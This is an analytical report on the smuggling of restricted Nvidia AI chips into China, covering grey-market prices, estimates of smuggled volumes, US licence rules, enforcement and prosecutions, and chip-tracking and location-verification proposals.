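Online listings suggest larger numbers but are less reliable. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for cards about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have been advertising the same machines.

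Sales of Blackwell servers rose sharply after Washington blocked exports of the H20 to China in April 2025. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* gives the price of a server with eight B200s as 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000). One company, Gate of the Era, took in almost $400 million, enough to buy 800 to 950 such servers, or roughly 7,000 GPUs.

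Dealers advertised on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and some promised the B300 before Nvidia began shipping it. They mostly sold ready-to-run servers and offered testing and after-sales support, according to DigiTimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

In November 2026 a Washington Post correspondent went to Huaqiangbei and asked for Blackwell hardware. A seller called Wu quoted about $3 million for a B300 server, and other sellers asked up to $3.4 million. Wu said he got his goods from Hong Kong and did not know where they came from before that. The journalists saw only RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards and could not verify that the B300 servers existed, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* nevertheless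 treats the offers as proof that the servers are easy to buy.

Another seller told the Post he also had Russian and Iranian customers. A reseller in Foshan, near Guangzhou, advertised 80 B300 servers to Russian buyers in October 2026, saying they were in Malaysia and would travel through Hong Kong. Researchers could not confirm that the reseller had ever shipped a restricted chip (TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*). If such offers are genuine, some chips that Chinese dealers sell never reach a Chinese user.

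### Middlemen with nothing to sell

The Chinese magazine Caijing spent time with the traders in autumn 2026 for an article that Wallstreetcn carried as *倒卖B300*. One of them, Zhou Zijie, had made money trading face-mask material during the pandemic. In August he flew to Shenzhen after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were there. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying, and every one he asked was a middleman like himself. After two months he had not completed a sale.

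Another middleman, Zhang Yilin, visited three warehouses in Hong Kong on 3 September and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. He also told the magazine that he had brought one B300 server from Japan in March and another in April. He thought each was worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan, and later learned that the pair would have sold for over 10 million yuan.

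Contracts are hard to enforce in this market. A server sold for future delivery at 7 million yuan might be worth more than 13 million when it arrives. If the dealer breaks the contract, pays a 30% penalty of 2.1 million and sells to someone else, he still makes 3.9 million more. Zhou claimed that all the servers available for immediate sale in Shenzhen came from broken contracts. He was surely exaggerating, but one server can clearly lead to two sales agreements and a dozen offers.

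Some people do have real stock. An investor called Lin Qian told Wallstreetcn's source that she and her partners had built a data centre in Guizhou province with about 512 H200s, 64 B300s and 128 H100s, and rented all of it to a large internet company. The article's wording suggests that these are servers, which would hold about 5,600 GPUs in total. If the figures count single GPUs, the total is 704.

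Many large Chinese companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, so renting from a private data centre suits them. Reuters reported this in April 2026, in an article The Standard published as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. In 2024, journalists thought the smuggled quantities were too small to interest technology giants, but that may no longer be true if the giants rent from companies like Lin's.

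### What prices show about supply

The table compares asking prices in China with prices in the United States. The B300 figures are for servers with eight GPUs.

| Date | Hardware | Price in China | US price | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| July 2025 | Eight-B200 server | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
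| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | B300 server | 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5–6 |

The last row gives a range because sources disagree about the American price. The Washington Post used $500,000 to $600,000, while listings cited by the South China Morning Post ran from $770,000 to $1.2 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

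The row for late 2025 is the most informative. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 that September, and within months Chinese dealers were charging only about 15% more for it than American sellers. Dealers can charge so little extra only if supply roughly meets demand at that price. A year earlier, renting Nvidia computing power cost less in China than in the United States (GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*). The small markup and the low rents both suggest that smuggling was substantial in 2024 and 2025, although China's legal purchases of H20s until April 2025 also held rents down.

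Prices then rose sharply. Four industry sources told Reuters that supply had dried up after American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026. Demand was also growing, with three Chinese AI developers reporting that their models processed up to six or seven times more text in February and March than in December. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that by June renting chips in China often cost as much as in America or more. Enforcement probably caused part of the increase, but the prices alone can't show how much.

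The US rule of 16 November against renting chips to Chinese companies pushed the markets inside and outside China further apart. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. American rents for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, while Chinese rents rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November.

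This has made smuggling far more profitable per server. A dealer who sold a B200 server in mid-2025 earned a little over $100,000 before costs, while the gap on a B300 server is now around $2 million. One Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had "long been out of stock", so fewer people may be earning that margin. But unwanted B300s in Malaysia are a tempting source for anyone who can get them across the border.

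### Repairs, extra memory and old chips

Nvidia does not service smuggled systems and argues that this makes them a poor investment. According to a Reuters summary of its position, building data centres from them is inefficient "both technically and financially" (The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*).

Independent workshops help meet demand for restricted chips. Gamers Nexus filmed one in Zhengzhou that rebuilt an RTX 4090 with twice the memory. The shop is not part of any smuggling network and repairs whatever customers bring in. Steve Burke of Gamers Nexus told ChinaTalk that he realised only while editing the film that such shops keep controlled GPUs in circulation. He knew of no American shop that adds memory to cards.

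Suppose 5% of cards fail each year. Without repairs, 77% would still work after five years. If workshops fixed four out of five failures, 95% would still work. Repairs keep smuggled chips in use for longer but bring no new ones into China.

Cards that already have a lot of memory have become much more expensive. Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that the price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 in June. Buyers also returned to older hardware. Five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

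A workshop that can replace a capacitor may not be able to keep thousands of linked GPUs running. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* leaves open how easily engineers outside Nvidia can do this. The Guizhou data centre was running at full load, which suggests they can do it at a moderate scale.

Used chips also make smuggled ones harder to count. China bought roughly 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls and about 237,000 A800s and H800s in the following year, all legally, according to ChinaTalk. A dealer with 50 A100s may be selling chips that were bought legally.

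### Scaling up the known diversions

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the total in April 2026. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an A100 as about a third. The unit ignores memory, so it undervalues some chips, such as the H20, which counts as only 0.15 but is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

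The median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Every smuggled chip leaves a lawful supply chain and reaches a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the chips leaving supply chains and once from the chips reaching users. Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results.

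The diversion calculation begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts them, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, and then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters are assumed to have detected. A simplified version goes like this:

1. The Supermicro entry is 141,000, but the model allows for only half of those servers having reached China. The midpoint is about 106,000.
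2. The Megaspeed entry is 111,000, and the model allows for anything from none to all of it. The midpoint is about 56,000.
3. The other cases add 28,000, which makes 190,000.
4. Multiplying by 80%, the median assumption for how accurate the reports are, leaves 152,000.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
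| 25% | 608,000 |
| 60% | 253,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

With the same evidence, the estimate is eight times as high at a rate of 10% as at 80%. The 25% row uses Epoch AI's median rate, and its result is close to the full simulation's median for this method, 530,000 chips (90% range 180,000 to 1.6 million). The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate.

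The 25% detection rate rests partly on comparisons with other crimes: authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that these are better guides than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals through financial records. The comparison is still loose, and the rate for chips would be lower on this count, because a tax office can demand records from the people it audits, while chip investigators often need records from Malaysia or Hong Kong.

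If investigators had found 25% of schemes of every size, there would be three unknown schemes as large as the Supermicro one for each known one. Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in one year, and few buyers are that large. Investigators have probably found more than a quarter of the biggest schemes and much less than a quarter of the small ones.

A 25% rate also multiplies every entry in the list by four, including the doubtful ones. The simplified total of 608,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs went to China, and rise to about 780,000 if all of them did.

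Smuggling cases can take years to come to light. In October 2026, after the estimate appeared, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, over sales he allegedly made in 2023 and 2024. Adding the roughly 8,500 GPUs in his case to the list would not automatically raise the estimated total, because the case also suggests that investigators eventually detect more smuggling than they had by April.

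### Multiplying sellers by sales

The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, a range consistent with the newspapers' counts of 70 and nearly 100. For 2025, when fewer reporters counted dealers, the range widens to 20–200. A typical dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller in 2024, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through such dealers and the rest through buyers who arrange their own imports, so the total becomes about 146,000. The full simulation accounts for a few very large sellers that pull the average above the typical figure.

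The sales figure affects the estimate much more than the number of dealers does, because the top of its range is 59 times the bottom. For April to July 2025, the model's range extends to even larger sellers, to account for companies like Gate of the Era. The estimate for both years together is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Caijing's account of Shenzhen suggests this figure may be too high. If many of the people who say they sell B300s are middlemen with no stock, a count of sellers overstates the number with chips, and several of them may report the same sale. Second-hand A100s and re-exports to Russia would also inflate the count. But reporters can't count dealers who never advertise, and the largest dealers have the least need to advertise.

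Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the method based on diversions. Because both have a long tail of very high values, the combined median of 660,000 is higher than the average of the two medians. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods have different errors, but they share some evidence. Three of the large traders appear in both lists, and Gate of the Era's popular Supermicro servers may be among those in the New York indictment.

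### Other estimates and the trade records

The table sets this beside two other estimates, in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

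CNAS modelled smuggling in 2024 by shell companies, which buy small quantities of chips from resellers, and by cloud companies, which buy large quantities and send some of them on. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips, or 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000 H100-equivalents because about a third of the chips in the model are A100s. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 as roughly equal to H100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

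ChinaTalk's own simulation put the 2025 total at 240,000. After prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its estimate by 30%, to 312,000. Most of the remaining difference from Epoch AI's estimate is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which fits what dealers were selling that summer.

The three estimates broadly agree, but they share sources, which weakens the support they give each other. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS, and all three depend on the same newspaper investigations. A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need, reached nearly the same 2.8 million H100-equivalents for all the computing power China owns or rents. But smuggled chips are only about a sixth of that, so even a large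 error in the smuggling estimate would barely change the total.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were Nvidia servers, it would cover about 56,000 GPUs at mid-2025 Chinese prices or 94,000 at Megaspeed's average import price. That would be 12% to 20% of the median estimate for all routes, which is about 466,000 chips.

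The difference has other possible causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Even so, a sixfold mismatch in one product, on a route that prosecutors have linked to smuggling, deserves an investigation by both customs services.

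C4ADS counted only shipments whose records explicitly mention restricted GPUs. It identified 50 of them, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the Malaysian discrepancy. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

### Which channels carry the most chips

Grouped by how the chips left the lawful supply chain, the cases that Epoch AI lists look like this:

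| Channel | Cases | Chips | Share of H100-equivalents | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker's insiders and a sham user | Supermicro | 80,000 | 50% | One guilty plea; trial due in March 2027 |
| Data centre operator | Megaspeed | 50,000 | 40% | No charges |
| Sham users in Singapore | Aperia, Li Ming | 15,600 | 6% | Charges, no verdict |
| Traders interviewed by reporters | Four traders | 9,300 | 3% | Interviews, some with documents |
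| Front companies in the United States | Hao Global, ALX, Janford | 3,800 | 1% | One guilty plea, two cases untried |
| Traveller's luggage | The student from Singapore | 6 | Less than 0.001% | Interview |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 90% of the alleged computing power on the list and are among its least certain entries. Prosecutors have said explicitly that $510 million of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, and Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that prosecutors believe at least half did. Hao Global's 1,776 chips, which make up 0.6% of the list, were the only ones backed by a guilty plea when it appeared.

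Later evidence has changed some entries. Earthmade's 8,500 GPUs would more than triple the figure for American companies. The Singapore figure may be too high because it assumes that Aperia's servers held H100s. Police have since said that the company sold 917 of the servers for an average of only about $109,000 each. Reuters found that companies linked to Megaspeed's founder had used up to 764 servers in China, worth $270 million, as security for financing. If each held eight GPUs, that is about 6,100 GPUs, or 12% of the number missing from Megaspeed. But the records do not show what chips the servers contained or how they entered the country (HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026)).

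Large schemes are also overrepresented in the list because they leave invoices, customs records and employees who talk, while a student with two cards leaves almost no evidence. If investigators have found half of the smuggling by schemes like Supermicro's and Megaspeed's but only a tenth of everything else, the total would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents, using the same discounts as before. The smaller channels would carry 47% of that total, compared with 15% if the detection rate were the same for all.

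Most of that 47% would still be freight, because couriers could plausibly account for 1% of the trade but hardly for 10%. Travellers carrying two chips at a time would have needed about 2,300 trips over two years, or three a day, to move 1% of the 466,000 chips, and that could have gone unnoticed. Moving 10% would have taken 32 trips a day, which would have been very hard to keep quiet.

Gaming cards may be the largest omission. No entry lists an RTX 4090 or 5090, although ALX allegedly shipped 4090s and Chinese workshops may be converting thousands of 5090s a day for use in servers. Any cards that came straight from factories in China would be missing too.

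## Licences, inspections and tracking of chips after sale

About 96% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases involves sham users or a data centre operator that cannot account for its stock. In those cases the seller mostly shipped to a real company with plausible papers, and any diversion came later. The US government can require a licence before such a shipment, inspect the buyer afterwards, or prosecute. Congress is also considering whether to require chips to report their approximate location.

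### Two licence requirements in one rule

The licence rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has two requirements, and a shipment can fall under either, both or neither. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts them in different parts of the export regulations.

Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, now needs a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

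The data-centre requirement applies anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also used in its January 2026 rule. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With B200s, 42 eight-GPU servers would be enough. Companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, count the same as Chinese ones.

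| | Five-country requirement | Data-centre requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Chips go to, or change hands in, a listed country | A data centre serves Chinese companies |
| Where it applies | Five countries | Everywhere |
| Minimum size | None, though a few licence exceptions remain | More than 12 million units of performance |
| Buyers with US headquarters | Exempt if the exporter files monthly reports | Not exempt |
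| Other exemption | None for a particular use | Systems used only to recommend products or content |
| Review of applications | Case by case | Case by case |

An American cloud company that fills a Malaysian data centre with H200s for Malaysian customers needs no licence, but the shipment must be reported. If the company rents 1,000 of those chips to Alibaba, it needs a licence under the data-centre requirement. A Japanese company that rents 1,000 H200s in Osaka to Alibaba also needs a licence, although Japan is not on the list of five countries. A Malaysian company that rents to Alibaba falls under both requirements.

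The American exemption depends on the company that receives or uses the chips abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Janford's Florida address would therefore not have been enough to exempt its shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The recipient or user would also have had to be an American company or have an American parent.

Chinese-owned companies must still meet the older requirement as well as these two, so they need a licence wherever they operate and however few chips they buy. Some exporters had doubted whether the older requirement still applied after the government dropped the Biden administration's worldwide rule, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

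### Doubts about the remote-access rule

BIS also says some rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. The bureau now interprets those words to cover chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

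Many lawyers and operators had understood the law differently. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules the idea that a ban nobody had noticed had been in force for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS had earlier advised that the service of providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

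If courts accept the new reading, investigators could bring cases without showing that any hardware reached China. For example, if Alibaba used most of one of Megaspeed's data centres, BIS could treat the export of the GPUs there as a violation even if they were all still in their racks. But a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice would have a good defence, at least against a criminal charge, which requires proof that it acted wilfully.

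BIS's authority to control rentals is also uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed them. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. If a court struck down the control on rentals, the five-country requirement would probably survive, because it regulates shipments of goods, which BIS has always done.

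The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing the rule, so this administration or a later one could well change it.

### What a licence can and cannot stop

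Before November, American suppliers alone decided whether to believe buyers in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS now reviews most of these orders before the chips leave, and considers how well the destination country controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. Company-1, the alleged sham user in the Supermicro case, might have deceived BIS with the same false leases. But BIS would have seen its orders from all suppliers together, and could have refused to license another shipment until somebody had seen the chips from the previous one running.

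Under the data-centre requirement, an exporter must collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator can't or won't provide it, the exporter is presumed to know that the data centre is serving restricted companies, according to Holland & Knight. The operator needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that did so before the rule have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027.

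The exempt American buyers are harder to monitor. Exporters must report each month's shipments to them by the first business day of the next month, so BIS may not learn of a shipment on 1 December until 4 January. The report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. National Law Review's list of required items does not include serial numbers. An inspector could use the report to check that a data centre in Johor has 64 servers, but not that they are the 64 that were shipped. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could easily add serial numbers to the final version.

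Licence requirements don't stop an exporter who lies about what is in the box. Hao Global's H200s needed a licence for China throughout, but the people shipping them declared them as adapters, which needed none. The five-country requirement also doesn't apply to a sham buyer in Taiwan, like the alleged one in the Keelung case.

Even honest applicants may have to wait for a licence. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that BIS's budget request for 2027 does not mention its existing licence backlog. If BIS takes six months to review a genuine Malaysian data centre, servers with a five-year life may lose a tenth of their value before anyone turns them on. Suppliers would then have more reason to press for approvals without proper review.

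### BIS staff and overseas checks

Officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) test what licence applicants write by carrying out end-use checks, which include visits before a licence is granted and post-shipment verifications. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of its work. The bureau reported roughly 1,500 of them worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, for controlled goods of every kind.

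BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and planned to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It had 25 by the April 2026 request for the 2027 budget, and now wants more than 65. At two visits a week for 45 weeks a year, 25 officers could make 2,250 visits and 65 could make 5,850. However, officers have other duties, and local embassy staff and visiting agents also carry out checks.

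Four surprise visits a year to 400 data centres would take 1,600 visits, more than BIS made for all goods in 2023, so the bureau would have to choose. It could reasonably make most of its visits to young companies that have bought thousands of GPUs, since few small buyers could move as many chips in a year as Megaspeed could.

Congress has been increasing the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but more slowly than the administration requests. For 2026 the administration requested $303 million and Congress provided $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The 2027 request is for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents. If Congress granted the same share of the request as it did for 2026, BIS would get about $350 million. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, but no enacted figure is known as of early December.

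Enforcement would receive $301 million of the requested total, up from $122 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). An earlier account of the request put the enforcement share at about $255 million. Both figures are well below the $510 million worth of servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in three weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

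Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument that new agents would bring in fines worth three to ten times their cost. Figures for fiscal year 2025 from David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, support the bottom of that range, at about 3.2 times the cost. The enforcement arm cost $87 million, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

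Fines are a poor measure of success against smugglers. Kessler (2026) called earlier penalties "anemic" in *FY27 BIS Budget*, and the bureau has since collected far more. But the large recent settlements were with Applied Materials ($252 million), Cadence ($95 million) and Bosch ($36 million), which have money and want to stay in business. A front company with three employees may have no money left to pay a fine. If Congress judged agents by the fines they collect, agents would have a reason to leave front companies alone.

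It is also unclear how many people BIS needs. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. A plan would have to settle how many visits BIS wants to make and to whom, and whether its officers can test a running server when they arrive, since six more officers who only count boxes would add little.

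### Charges, pleas and verdicts

Prosecutors in three countries have charged 30 people in the cases below. Two have pleaded guilty, and no trial verdicts or sentences are known.

| Case | People charged | Goods | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and the relabelling network, Houston | 3 | $160.8 million ordered; about $50 million reached China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
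| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | 2 | One order of $28.4 million; at least 21 shipments | No plea or verdict known |
| Janford, Tampa | 4 | 400 A100s allegedly exported; two loads stopped | No plea or verdict known |
| Thai companies' orders, Atlanta | 3 | 750 servers ordered; sale fell through | No verdict known |
| Supermicro, New York | 3 | $2.5 billion of orders; at least $510 million allegedly to China | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw's trial due in March 2027; Chang at large |
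| Earthmade, Los Angeles | 1 | More than $300 million | Charged in October 2026 |
| Aperia and others, Singapore | 5 | $390 million of transactions | No verdict known |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 9 | 74 servers allegedly to China; 56 stopped | No verdict known |

EconoTimes reports that a court excluded key evidence in an American case, but does not name the case, so any American case still awaiting trial may be weaker than its charges suggest. Courts can exclude evidence that investigators obtained improperly, for example by searching a phone without a valid warrant, even if the goods went to China as alleged.

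Charges seem to affect the trade well before a verdict. B300 servers became scarce in China after the Supermicro indictment, though rising demand probably contributed. Fear of arrest probably affects the trade more than the length of any eventual sentence.

The main weakness of prosecutions is delay. When prosecutors charged Greg Lui, an H100 bought in the first year of his alleged scheme was already more than halfway through a five-year working life. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring an export case. In February, David Peters asked Congress to extend this to ten, which would help with schemes that are discovered late. He also argued that the maximum civil fine, about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, is too low. Raising it would deter server makers more than shell companies.

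Tips can help find smugglers sooner, as they did in New Jersey and Singapore, but a longer limit does not. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines their information leads to. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays the same percentages for tips about financial fraud. The chip bill is not known to have become law.

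A fine of twice the value of the $30.3 million of goods detained in New Jersey would be about $61 million, so a tip could earn $6 million to $18 million if the fine were paid. As with Lutnick's argument, the difficulty is that a front company may not have the money. If it had only $500,000 in the bank, the informant would get $50,000 to $150,000, which might still interest a warehouse worker but not an executive. Congress could solve this by paying rewards from a common pool that includes fines from large companies. It would also need to make clear that a forwarder's clerk in Malaysia can claim a reward, because many useful witnesses work there.

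### Serial numbers and hidden trackers

If each seller recorded the serial numbers of the GPUs it sold and passed the record on, an investigator who found a GPU in Shanghai could trace it back through its owners to the one who couldn't explain where it went. Grunewald and Aird proposed such a registry in 2023, combined with random inspections.

No complete record exists of where chips go after sale. Huang told senators that chips reach China from "our customers' customers' customer", and Nvidia has little right to demand records from companies so far from its own sales. BIS could make keeping such a record a licence condition. The record would help most when a recorded chip turns up in the wrong place, as with the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai, and least when nobody outside China ever sees the chip again.

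Hidden trackers follow individual shipments. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had put location devices in the packaging of some server shipments, or in the servers, from makers including Dell and Supermicro. A tracker can show that a crate declared for Malaysia went on to Hong Kong, a leg of the journey that American records miss. It can also give prosecutors evidence that doesn't depend on a foreign government.

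Agents need a reason to put a tracker in a particular shipment, and the tracker gives them no information about the thousands of others. It runs on a battery, and whoever unpacks the goods may find it. Traders know that such devices exist. Trackers are therefore most useful once a tip or an odd declaration has raised suspicion, which may be why agents use them sparingly.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

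Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring service when the company described it in December 2025. A small program on each server reports data such as power use, temperature and software settings to a central system, so that an operator can spot faults across thousands of GPUs.

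The same reports can show that a GPU is running and which one it is, but only if the machine's owner has installed the program. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so an optional system will mostly collect reports from honest customers.

The reporting software would be more useful if buyers above some size had to run it, because a missing report would then be a reason to investigate. If each of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs had been required to report once a month, Nvidia would within weeks have had the serial numbers of the 50,000 or so that did not, instead of learning the total from customs records years later. Some of those GPUs would have been in boxes, but an inspector could have used the serial numbers to decide which boxes to open.

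Nvidia would still be checking its own customers. Huang said the company had created the post of vice-president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls, and he promised to share information with the government. That promise would be easier to verify if Nvidia had to send BIS the list of GPUs that are not reporting.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

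Location verification adds a chip's rough location to these reports. A trusted server in a known place sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU signs with a secret key stored in the chip and returns. The signature proves which GPU answered, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The server also measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, whose speed *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. The message has to go to the GPU and back, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the GPU is within *ct*/2 of the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 300,000 × 0.008 / 2 = 1,200 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

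| Reply time in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 450 km | All of China |
| 8 milliseconds | 1,200 km | All of China |
| 16 milliseconds | 2,400 km | Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing, but not the island of Hainan |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | No Chinese city |

The GPU in the last row could be in China, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. The test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, so a slow reply should lead to more questions before any accusation.

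Several things slow an honest reply:

- Light in optical fibre travels at only about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.
- Cables rarely run straight. A message from Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away, would need 3.1 milliseconds for the round trip on a perfectly direct fibre and may well take 8.
- Routers and busy networks add delays that change from minute to minute. The server can repeat the test a hundred times and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time.
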